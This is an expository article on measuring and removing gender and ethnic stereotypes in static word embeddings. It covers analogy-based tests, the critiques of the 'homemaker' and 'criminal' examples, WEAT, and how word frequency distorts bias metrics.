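# Debiasing Word Embeddings: Removing Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes from Word Vectors, and Whether to Try

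## Word vectors and the stereotypes in them

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word in a computer program. Software computes the numbers from a large body of text (a corpus), based on which words appear near each other. Words used in similar ways get similar lists, so a program can treat "doctor" and "physician" as related even though they are spelled differently.

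The method also picks up how people write about women and men, and about ethnic groups. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that a popular set of vectors reproduces gender stereotypes, including the one in the title, and proposed removing them geometrically, a kind of repair usually called debiasing. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of a stereotype these repairs remove, and whether removal is the right aim. Much of that argument depends on how the vectors are made.

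### Learning from neighbouring words

The best-known training software is word2vec, which Google released in 2013. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) described two versions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The continuous bag-of-words version predicts a missing word from the average of the vectors of the words around it, and it worked best with four words on either side. The skip-gram version predicts the nearby words from the one in the middle. Neither needs a person to label anything, because the text supplies both the input words and the words to predict.

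Take skip-gram and a sentence such as "the nurse checked on the patient". Every word in the vocabulary has two vectors, one for when it sits in the middle and one for when it appears as a neighbour, and both start out as random numbers. Training picks the pair "nurse" and "patient" and adjusts their numbers slightly so that their dot product rises. (The dot product of two lists is what one gets by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.) If that were all, every vector would drift towards every other. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore used a trick they call negative sampling: for each real neighbour the program also draws a few random words and pushes their dot products with "nurse" down. For a single real pair, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

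log σ(c · w) + Σ log σ(−nᵢ · w)

Here w is the vector for "nurse", c is the neighbour vector for "patient", the nᵢ are the neighbour vectors of the random words, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two to five random words are enough for a large corpus, and five to twenty suit a small one. The method is fast enough that one machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day.

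This procedure places the vectors for "nurse" and "midwife" close together without using a dictionary, because both are trained to predict words like "patient" and "hospital". This would happen even if the two words never appeared in the same sentence.

GloVe, a rival method from Stanford University in 2014, starts by counting. It tabulates how often each word occurs near each other word in the whole corpus, then looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the co-occurrence probabilities. The Stanford NLP Group explains the design with the words "ice" and "steam". "Solid" occurs more often near "ice", and "gas" more often near "steam". "Water" is common near both, and "fashion" is rare near both. So if one divides the probability of a word near "ice" by its probability near "steam", the ratio is large for "solid", small for "gas" and close to 1 for the two words that do not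 help to tell ice from steam. And because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the ratio turns into a difference between vectors:

(ice − steam) · solid ≈ log [ P(solid near ice) / P(solid near steam) ]

### Similarity, difference and direction

The standard way to compare two words is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

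where ‖u‖ is the length of u. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out of the calculation. If one first scales every vector to length 1, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, the cosine is simply the dot product. Among the nearest neighbours of "frog" in GloVe are "frogs", "toad" and "litoria", which is a genus of tree frogs.

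A single similarity score cannot show how two words are alike, though. "Man" and "woman" have similar vectors because both words name people, but they are also opposites. The difference between their vectors represents how they differ, and *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that such differences are roughly the same for pairs of words with the same relationship. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a point very close to "queen". To answer an analogy question, a program computes this point and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. The word2vec version of the test excludes the three words in the question from the search.

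Early word vectors solved analogies less reliably than the famous example suggests. The 2013 vectors produced the right word for just under 40 percent of 8,000 grammatical questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?" Guessing would have been right a small fraction of 1 percent of the time. Later vectors do better. *A New Pair of GloVes* (Carlson, Bauer and Manning, 2025) reports about 72 percent accuracy on a broader set of some 19,500 questions, both for the original 300-number GloVe vectors and for a newly trained set.

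The "ice" and "steam" argument explains most of why the subtraction works. Words like "throne" occur near "king" and "queen" alike, so they cancel. Words like "her" occur more often near "queen" than near "king", by about as much as they occur more often near "woman" than near "man". If this holds for context words in general, the difference between "queen" and "king" must nearly equal the difference between "woman" and "man". Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, analysed a model where each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or masculine) and each attribute affects the surrounding words independently of the rest. In that model, vectors built from the logarithms of co-occurrence satisfy the king and queen equation exactly.

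Their model also explains an odd earlier finding, that the analogy survives even when researchers delete from the corpus statistics the pairs that express it, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The gender difference is spread across the contexts of thousands of words, so it does not depend on a few sentences. The same is probably true of stereotypes, in which case removing the sentences that state them openly would leave much of the pattern in place.

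A difference such as "she" minus "he" also gives a direction along which to measure any other word. Let g be this difference scaled to length 1. For a word w, the dot product w · g measures how far w extends along g, and the projection (w · g)g is the part of w that lies along g. Suppose, for example, that "nurse" has length 1 and w · g is 0.3. Then "nurse" leans 0.3 towards "she", and the remainder, about 0.95 long, is at right angles to g. Projecting the direction out means subtracting 0.3g and keeping the remainder. The central step of hard debiasing, the 2016 method, is this subtraction.

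### Why counting phrases misleads

Counting phrases is a poor substitute for the geometry of word vectors when measuring gender associations, because writers mention gender when it is unexpected and leave it out when they think the reader will assume it. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", as Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". A program that went by these counts would rate nursing as a more male occupation than playing quarterback in American football. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, use the term "reporting bias" for the general problem that how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

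The vector for "nurse" nonetheless lies nearer to "woman" than to "man". Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) offer an account of how this happens in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*. Two words have a first-order association if they occur near each other, as in "she is a nurse", and a second-order association if they occur near the same other words. Comparing two vectors measures second-order association. When Rekabsaz and colleagues broke this comparison down by context word for Wikipedia text, the words that pulled "nurse" most strongly towards the female side included "midwife", "matron" and "nursing". "Surgeon", "enlisted" and "sergeant" pulled it towards the male side.

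Bolukbasi and colleagues consider the vectors' use of shared contexts an advantage, since it can get round reporting bias. Rekabsaz and colleagues think it distorts the measurement, because a word can be close to "midwife", the name of a job, for reasons that have nothing to do with women. Their own measure uses only direct co-occurrence with words such as "she" and "woman", and it tracked the actual share of women in American occupations more closely than the vector comparisons did.

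Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, also counted words, but within a ten-word window, and they corrected for how often the women's and men's words occur overall. On Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear around women's words as around men's. Across occupations, their counts correlated with the actual share of women at 0.69, against 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe vectors. So the misleading results come from raw counts of set phrases. A wider window picks up sentences like "she trained as a nurse", which don't need the word "female", and the count then agrees with the vectors. Valentini and colleagues caution that one cannot tell from the vectors alone whether an association comes from words that occur together or only from contexts they share.

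### Which associations count as bias

Many gender associations are harmless, and removing them all would damage the vocabulary. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore divide words into two groups. Gender-specific words, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", have gender in their definition, so it is fine for "brother" to be closer to "man" than to "woman". All other words, such as "nurse", "flight attendant" and "shoes", are gender-neutral. "Nurse" can be close to "woman" without bias, since nurses and women are both people, but being closer to "woman" than to "man" is a sign of bias.

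Direct bias occurs when a gender-neutral word is closer to one word in a gendered pair than to the other. Indirect bias occurs between two gender-neutral words. For example, "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because both "receptionist" and "softball" have female associations. "Receptionist" would still be close to "softball" even if "she", "he" and every other gendered word were deleted from the vocabulary.

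Indirect bias is harder to measure than direct bias. "Mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they are also close because geometry is a branch of mathematics. Most associations mix gender with other things, and there is no list of correct answers for how much of a given similarity is due to gender.

### What depended on the vectors in 2016

By 2016 word vectors had become a standard component. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that there were hundreds of papers or more on the vectors and their uses, which included web search, the automatic reading of résumés, and sentiment analysis, which classifies text as favourable or unfavourable. Developers rarely trained their own vectors, since they could download a ready-made set such as Google's, which was produced from news articles and had 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Any stereotype in those vectors was passed on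 to every program that used them.

The paper's main example of harm is a search for a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's directory has 127 student pages that differ only in the names. Word vectors can improve the search because they relate "PhD student" to "graduate research assistant". But they also place computing terms closer to men's names than to women's, so if two pages differed only in the names "John" and "Mary", the search would rank John's higher. Bolukbasi and colleagues present this as a hypothetical case. It illustrates how gender bias in the vectors could affect a person, but does not show how often that happens in working systems.

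### Fixed vectors in 2025 and 2026

Word2vec and GloVe give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the drawback with "bank", whose single vector has to cover both a financial institution and the side of a river. Current language models compute a new vector for each occurrence from the words around it, so the two senses get different vectors. But these models still contain a table of fixed vectors. According to *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing* (Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen, 2026), the first layer typically looks up a stored vector for each piece of text and passes it to the rest of the network. Researchers are still studying how much of a word's meaning that table contains. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) investigates this by grouping the stored vectors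 into clusters and inspecting them.

The later layers of a language model change word vectors a great deal. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Kawin Ethayarajh, who found that in BERT, an early language model, a fixed vector could account for less than 5 percent of the variation in a word's context-dependent vectors. Results about debiasing fixed vectors therefore need separate evidence before they can be applied to language models.

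Research has mostly moved on to the newer kind. Fixed vectors remain in use mainly because looking them up in a stored list takes almost no computation. *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact encoder for Russian sentences, says they suit slow processors, little memory and limited hardware. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) is aimed at smartphones and collections of billions of sentences. Researchers now derive many new fixed vectors from transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and current language models. One tool, Model2Vec, runs a whole vocabulary through a larger sentence-representation model and compresses the results into a model that is about 500 times faster. Presumably such vectors inherit whatever associations the larger model had.

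The older kind is still in use too. Carlson and colleagues retrained GloVe partly because the 2014 vectors have no entry for "covid". About three quarters of the training text for one of their two new sets is newswire from 1994 to 2010, so those "2024" vectors reflect a good deal of the language of the 1990s. People are also still trying to debias such vectors. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings* (Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) covers word2vec and GloVe, and stereotypes about combinations of gender and race.

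Researchers also use fixed vectors as research tools. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses them as a baseline for judging claims about what language models represent internally, since plain word associations predict things like a city's coordinates fairly well. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) uses them to trace associations with race and gender through historical newspapers. Debiased vectors would be useless for that work because the stereotypes are what it measures, but the same stereotypes are a defect when a company uses the vectors to sort job applications. This raises the questions of whether anyone can remove the stereotypes while keeping what makes the vectors useful, and whether anyone should try.

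## Finding stereotypes with analogies

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested Google's news vectors for stereotypes in two ways. They measured where occupations fall between "she" and "he", and they wrote a program that searches the vocabulary for word pairs that differ in the way "she" and "he" do. The analogy in their title came from an older rule for solving analogies, not from either test, and most of the later criticism concerns that rule.

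They started with the 50,000 most frequent entries in the vocabulary and kept only lower-case words and phrases under 20 characters long, which left 26,377. They hired workers in the United States to provide human judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked the workers about stereotypes rather than bias, because people agree more about their culture's stereotypes and may feel more comfortable rating those than discussing their own biases.

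### Occupations between "she" and "he"

For the occupation test, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected each occupation word onto the difference between the vectors for "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse, receptionist and librarian fell at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper, protege and philosopher at the "he" end. Ten workers then judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The rank correlation between the projections and the workers' ratings was 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The researchers repeated the projection with GloVe vectors learned from web pages, and the two sets of projections had a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not peculiar to news articles or to word2vec.

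A correlation of 0.51 is moderate. The order of several hundred occupations is somewhat informative, but the score of any one occupation is unreliable. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations with ten different gendered pairs, and only about a quarter of the occupations leaned the same way for all ten. "Surgeon" leaned male with "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man", and the plural "surgeons" leaned female even with "she" and "he". Some of the ten pairs are odd choices for measuring gender ("gal" and "guy", "Mary" and "John"), and Zhang and colleagues found that plainer opposites such as "she" and "he" were the most stable.

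### Generating pairs of words

Where an ordinary analogy question supplies three words, the 2016 generator starts from only two, "she" and "he", and looks for pairs x and y such that "she is to x as he is to y" makes a good analogy. It gives every pair a score:

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is high when the difference between x and y runs parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". The threshold δ (delta) is the greatest distance allowed between x and y, and Bolukbasi and colleagues set it to 1. Since all their vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two words is 2 − 2cos(x, y), so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. This is a strict requirement, since Zhang and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.13 between randomly chosen words. Without the threshold, the best female partner for almost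 any word would be "her", because "her" is so much more feminine than most words.

They also tried a simpler score, which requires x − y to match she − he in length as well as direction. Some of the pairs it ranked highly have little to do with gender, such as "east" and "west", "thousands" and "tens", and "unemployment rate" and "jobless rate". The score they chose found pairs such as "volleyball" and "football", and "interior designer" and "architect".

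The program listed the highest-scoring pairs, using each x only once. Ten workers judged whether each of the top 150 pairs made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. According to the paper, 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", got at least five votes as gender-appropriate, and 29 got at least five votes as stereotyped. All ten workers called "midwife" and "doctor" a stereotype, nine called "sewing" and "carpentry" one, and six called "cupcakes" and "pizzas" one. Most of the remaining pairs were neither, and some were noise, like "kinda" and "guy".

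In the paper's appendix, 38 pairs have five or more stereotype votes and 29 have six or more, so the cut-off used to get the figure of 29 was probably six, not the stated five. A cut-off of five would raise the stereotyped share from 19 to 25 percent.

*Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), a workshop paper from the month before, reports similar results from a longer run, in which the same kind of program produced 1,000 pairs. Workers chose "stereotype" in 21 percent of their judgements and "nonsensical" in 32 percent. About half the pairs received no stereotype votes. Those unanimously judged to be stereotypes included "surgeon" and "nurse", "accountant" and "paralegal", and "Hummer" and "minivan".

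There are two reasons to read these shares with care. First, the instructions for the 150 pairs gave workers "doctors are men and nurses are women" as an example of a stereotype, and four of the seven pairs that received nine or ten stereotype votes were medical. Workers would probably have recognised those pairs anyway, but the votes are not fully independent of the instructions. Second, the program picked the 150 pairs from about 348 million possible pairs in a vocabulary of 26,377 words because their differences were most like the difference between "she" and "he". The 19% share of stereotypes applies only to those 150 pairs and does not measure how common stereotypes are among word pairs in general.

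### Where "homemaker" came from

The standard rule for analogy questions goes by the name 3CosAdd, because it combines three cosines. For "a is to b as c is to what?", it returns the word d with the highest value of

cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

When the vectors have length 1, this picks the same word as the "king" and "queen" arithmetic, and the usual software again skips a, b and c.

If a is "man", b is "computer programmer" and c is "woman", the rule returns "homemaker". This is the most famous example of bias in word vectors, but the 2016 generator could not have produced the pair, so it was not among the 150 that the workers rated. "Computer programmer" is only the 57,255th most frequent entry in the Google vectors, according to *Fair Is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2020), so it fell outside the 50,000 entries that Bolukbasi and colleagues started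 from.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the example does not show gender bias. "Man" and "woman" have a cosine similarity of 0.77, so the vector between them is short, with a length of about 0.68 compared with about 1.3 for two random words. Adding a short vector to "computer programmer" gives a point that is still close to "computer programmer", so nearby words are likely answers whether or not they are related to gender. "Homemaker" is one of these words, with a similarity of 0.50 to "computer programmer". The same rule answers "man is to apple as woman is to what?" with "apples". Zhang and colleagues also took 550 word pairs unrelated to gender, such as singulars with their plurals and countries with their capitals, and tested whether the rule could find the second word from the first using "man" and "woman" as the model. It did so for 22 percent of all the pairs and 76 percent of the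 plural-noun pairs.

I think this explains only part of the result. Similarity explains why "homemaker" was a candidate, but the word also had to score higher than every other word near "computer programmer", including the names of more closely related jobs. It presumably did so because it leans so strongly towards "woman"; it was the most female occupation in the 2016 ranking.

Still, the example is sensitive to wording. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, an earlier version of their paper, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) replaced "computer programmer" with similar terms. With "programmer", "homemaker" dropped to 165th place among the answers, and with "coder" it dropped to 13,374th. A general association between men and programming should not depend on such a small change in wording.

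### The answer the software skips

The obvious unbiased answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" is "doctor". But the usual software never returns a word that is already in the question, so it has to pick another word that is close to "doctor" and leans towards "woman", such as "nurse" or "gynecologist". Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to call the vectors biased for failing to give an answer that the software rules out.

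The restriction is harmless for "king" and "actor" because they have separate female counterparts, "queen" and "actress". "Doctor" has no such counterpart, so it is unclear what a correct fourth word would be.

Nissim and colleagues changed the software so that it could return any word and ran the well-known questions again on the Google vectors:

| Question | Input words skipped | Input words allowed |
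| --- | --- | --- |
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The software does not produce the often quoted analogy "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse", even when it excludes the input words from its answers. The query has to use "he" and "she" instead of "man" and "woman" to get "nurse".

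The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are free of stereotypes, because allowing the input words also makes the method fail on ordinary analogies. Average accuracy across the types of question fell from 71 percent to 21 percent. Accuracy on plural nouns fell from 86 percent to 5 percent, and "man is to king as woman is to what?" now returned "king". Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, had already found the same problem with vectors learned from Wikipedia and other web text, where 98 percent of the answers were words from the question when the input words were allowed.

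The formula shows why. The lean of a word d is defined here as cos(d, woman) − cos(d, man). In the question about doctors, "doctor" scores 1 plus its own lean, because its similarity to itself is 1. Any other word scores its similarity to "doctor" plus its lean. To beat "doctor", its lean must exceed that of "doctor" by more than 1 minus the similarity between the two words. For "homemaker" to beat "computer programmer", the gap in lean would have to exceed 0.5. Zhang and colleagues measured the lean of some 48,000 common words and found a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the required gap is roughly ten times the typical spread. Almost no stereotype could be strong enough to produce such a gap, so the answer "doctor" is not evidence that the vectors are free of bias.

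So the question about doctors is a bad test with or without the restriction. The longer lists are more useful. With input words allowed as answers, Nissim and colleagues printed the top ten for the question and for its reverse, "woman is to doctor as man is to what?" Both lists begin with "doctor". Further down, the answers for "woman" include "nurse", "pediatrician" and "midwife", while those for "man" include "surgeon", "cardiologist" and "neurosurgeon". That looks like a stereotype about medical work, and the first answers alone don't show it. Nissim and colleagues do not dispute that the vectors contain human biases, but they object to this way of demonstrating it.

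### Threshold and vocabulary

The 2016 score has settings of its own, and they matter. Nissim and colleagues fixed one word as "doctor", used "man" and "woman" in place of "he" and "she", and looked for the best partner on the female side under different thresholds and vocabulary sizes. The 2020 version gives these answers:

| Vocabulary | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 1.0 | δ = 1.1 | δ = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
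| 10,000 words | doctors | nurse | nurse | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 words | doctors | nurse | midwife | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| 500,000 words | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife | nurse midwife |

The original settings, 50,000 words and a threshold of 1, give "midwife". "Gynecologist" is the 51,839th most frequent entry, so a slightly larger vocabulary would have replaced this stereotyped answer with a kind of doctor. If the input words are allowed as answers, a threshold of 0.5 or less gives "doctor" itself, and one of 1.5 or more gives "she". There is no obvious way to choose the right value, because there are no correct answers to tune it against.

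(The 2019 version also criticised the threshold for excluding words that are too close to the query word. In fact it excludes words that are too far away, and the 2020 version describes it correctly.)

The table shows how easily a single pair changes. We can't tell from it how the count of 29 in 150 would change, because Nissim and colleagues did not collect new crowd ratings at other settings. I would guess that many pairs would be replaced and the overall share would change less, but someone would have to test this.

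### The reversed query

Work on ethnic stereotypes gives the clearest warning about choosing queries. To extend debiasing to race and religion, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, trained word2vec on about 56 million sentences posted on Reddit by users in the United States. They used analogies to show that the vectors were biased before debiasing.

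The analogy in the title of Manzini and colleagues' paper, "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police", is the reverse of what they found. To complete "black is to criminal as caucasian is to what?", a program should compute criminal − black + caucasian. In the first version of the paper, they accidentally swapped the two groups and computed criminal − caucasian + black, which gave "police" as one of the answers. They had therefore found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", but they printed the reverse as evidence of prejudice against black people. Nissim and colleagues confirmed the mistake with Manzini and colleagues.

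Manzini and colleagues read down a list of answers looking for ones that reflected bias, and they found some even though a swapped sign had made the query backwards. Swapping a sign is an easy mistake, but anyone who uses this method should worry that the results still looked right. With enough answers to choose from, a reader who expects a stereotype will probably find one in either direction.

Later versions corrected the query, but the reporting remained selective. Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the second version's six analogies with the same vectors. In five of them, an input word ranked above the reported answer, and in three, the reported answer did not rank first even with input words excluded. The third version used a new set of six analogies, and they could not reasonably reproduce four of them, even among the top ten answers. In the worst case, "christian is to familial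 as muslim is to warzone", the reported word ranked about 7,172nd on average. The second version's examples also reached a wider audience when the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of them in the opening speech of the association's 2019 conference.

### How much of the 2016 result stands

The generator avoids the worst of these problems. Its only inputs are "she" and "he", so nobody chooses to ask about doctors or programmers. Bolukbasi and colleagues also had the workers rate all 150 pairs and published every vote, including the votes on nonsensical pairs. Nissim and colleagues accept that this method leaves much less room for subjective choices.

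The generator cannot pair "doctor" with "doctor" either, since the difference between a word and itself has no direction. This matters less here because an analogy question about doctors must return some word, whereas the generator's list need not include "doctor" at all. Given vectors without stereotypes, the list could contain only pairs like "queen" and "king" and noise. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the generator on debiased vectors, it produced far fewer stereotyped pairs, so the procedure alone does not create them.

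Zhang and colleagues extend their similarity objection to the generator, arguing that it just returns pairs of similar words. They state its condition as a distance of exactly 1, but the rule is a distance of at most 1. More importantly, closeness only makes a pair eligible. The generator ranks eligible pairs by how nearly the difference between their vectors is parallel to "she" minus "he", and there is no reason for "apple" and "apples" to rank high on that measure.

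Together with the occupation test, the analogy results are decent evidence that the Google vectors contain gender associations that Americans recognise as stereotypes. The exact share of 19 percent is less reliable because of the vote count, the example in the instructions and the arbitrary threshold. The "homemaker" analogy adds almost no evidence.

### Using analogies as evidence

Some of the following rules come from Linzen and from Nissim and colleagues, and the rest follow from the cases above.

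- Decide in advance what an unbiased answer would be. If the software skips that word, don't ask the question.
- Report the settings: the scoring rule, whether input words are allowed, the size of the vocabulary and any threshold.
- Print the top ten answers in order, rather than the most striking one, and do the same for the reversed question.
- Try near-synonyms. When Nissim and colleagues replaced "caucasian" with the more common word "white", the reported answer "lawful" fell from 13th place to 40th.
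- Compare the result with a method that ignores the analogy. Linzen found that simply returning the nearest neighbour of the third word solved 70 percent of plural questions, and moving in the opposite direction to the correct one still solved 45 percent. If the nearest neighbour of "computer programmer" gives the same answer as the full question, the answer is not evidence about gender.
- To make a claim about a whole set of vectors, generate the pairs automatically and have people rate all of them, without putting one of the expected answers in the instructions.
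- To test a specific association, such as women with family and men with careers, use many words for each idea and average over them, as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) does.

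## Measuring associations with groups of words

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces the single analogy with averages over lists of words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are much quicker at labelling flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than the other way round, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a measure of association. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of speed. Most researchers cite a later version of the paper, published in *Science* in 2017.

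### How the test works

The test needs four lists of words. Two target lists, X and Y, contain the things to compare, such as flowers and insects. Two attribute lists, A and B, stand for ideas, such as pleasant and unpleasant. Each target word w gets a score:

s(w) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B)

A positive score means that w is closer to A than to B. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in X minus the sum of the scores in Y. The effect size is

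d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which divides the target words into two lists of the original size in every possible way. The p-value is the share of these divisions with a larger test statistic than the original lists.

In this small example with invented cosines, X contains "engineer" and "mechanic", Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", A contains "he" and "man", and B contains "she" and "woman".

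| Target word | he | man | she | woman | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| engineer | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| mechanic | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| nurse | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.14 |
| librarian | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The test statistic is 0.16 − (−0.16) = 0.32. The two averages are 0.08 and −0.08, and the standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.092, so the effect size is 0.16 / 0.092, or about 1.75. There are six ways to divide four words into an X pair and a Y pair, and none gives a statistic above 0.32, so the p-value is 0 by the paper's definition. But the real division is one of the six, so a random division would give 0.32 one time in six, which makes the effect size of 1.75 very weak evidence here.

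The effect size cannot exceed 2. If the averages of two equally long lists are a distance D apart, each is D/2 from the overall average, so the standard deviation of all the scores must be at least D/2. The effect size reaches 2 only when all the words within each list have the same score. It measures how cleanly the two lists separate, so it can be large even when the difference between them is tiny. If every cosine in the example were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.75.

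### Results for flowers, names and careers

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors that the Stanford group had trained on 840 billion words of web text. They took all their word lists from earlier studies of people, so they could not pick words to get the result they expected.

| Target lists | Attribute lists | Words per target list | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects | Pleasant and unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 |
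| Musical instruments and weapons | Pleasant and unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names | Pleasant and unpleasant | 32 | 1.41 |
| The same two groups, names from a résumé experiment | Pleasant and unpleasant | 16 | 1.50 |
| Names from the résumé experiment again | Pleasant and unpleasant, shorter lists | 16 | 1.28 |
| Men's and women's names | Career and family | 8 | 1.81 |
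| Mathematics and arts | Male and female | 8 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts | Male and female | 8 | 1.24 |

The p-values range from about 0.01 for the last two rows to less than one in ten million for the longer lists. Google's word2vec vectors also gave large and significant effects in every test.

The résumé names come from a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to get an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues assumed that a name's closeness to pleasant words could stand in for an interview invitation. Their result shows that the names carry the association in web text, but not that this association explains the employers' decisions.

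These effect sizes can't be compared with the psychologists' own. For careers and family, 38,797 people who took the test online produced an effect size of 0.72, against 1.81 for the vectors. That doesn't make web text two and a half times as biased as people, because the psychologists' figure depends on how much response times vary among people, whereas WEAT's depends on how much scores vary among words. A set of vectors gives something like the average association of everyone who wrote the corpus, and there is no way to see how much those writers differ. Nor are they a sample of any particular population. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues rule out the comparison themselves, and the usual labels for small, medium and large effects (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8) don't apply for the same reason.

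### Jobs and first names in official statistics

The same paper also compared the vectors with US statistics. For each of 50 occupations, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took the average similarity to eight female words, subtracted the average similarity to eight male words, and divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen similarities. The result had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each occupation in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2015 data. For 50 first names that both men and women use, such as Kelly and Jamie, the correlation with the share of women among people with the name was 0.84. The name statistics came from the 1990 census, and their age may have weakened the correlation.

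The correlation of 0.90 is well above the 0.71 that Valentini, Rosati and colleagues got with a different set of occupations. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues could use only single words, so they shortened "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped occupations with no such short form. A correlation also can't show whether the vectors exaggerate the differences between occupations, because it would still be 0.90 if all those differences were doubled.

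The result still makes debiasing harder to justify in general terms, because the association of "nurse" with women is both a stereotype and a fair reflection of who does the job. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues concluded that systems must compensate for prejudice because nobody can remove it entirely.

### Frequent and rare words

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, and a vector's length depends on how often the word occurs. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that this can produce a bias where the text has none. Suppose "door" has a dot product of 3 with both "man" and "woman", so it is equally associated with both. If the vectors for "door", "man" and "woman" have lengths of 2, 3 and 2.5, the cosines are 0.5 for "man" and 0.6 for "woman", and "door" appears to lean female. When vectors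 reproduce the statistics of the corpus exactly, an unbiased word scores 0 only if the two attribute words are equally frequent.

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. This part of their proof supports a weaker claim, because the same distortion could cancel out a real bias in the other direction. They also expected little distortion for gender, reasoning that pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common in most corpora. In Wikipedia, though, "man" is nearly twice as frequent as "woman", and "he" occurs 11.8 million times while "she" occurs 3.5 million times.

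Those counts come from *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* by Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), who shuffled all the words of Wikipedia, trained word2vec and GloVe vectors on the result, and scored each word for gender. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so any lean had to come from frequency. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times leaned male on average, by a wide margin. With GloVe, rare words leaned female.

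The ratio of co-occurrence counts used by Valentini, Rosati and colleagues did better. It showed a slight male skew at all frequencies but no clear dependence on frequency. However, it misses synonyms, so it may need longer word lists.

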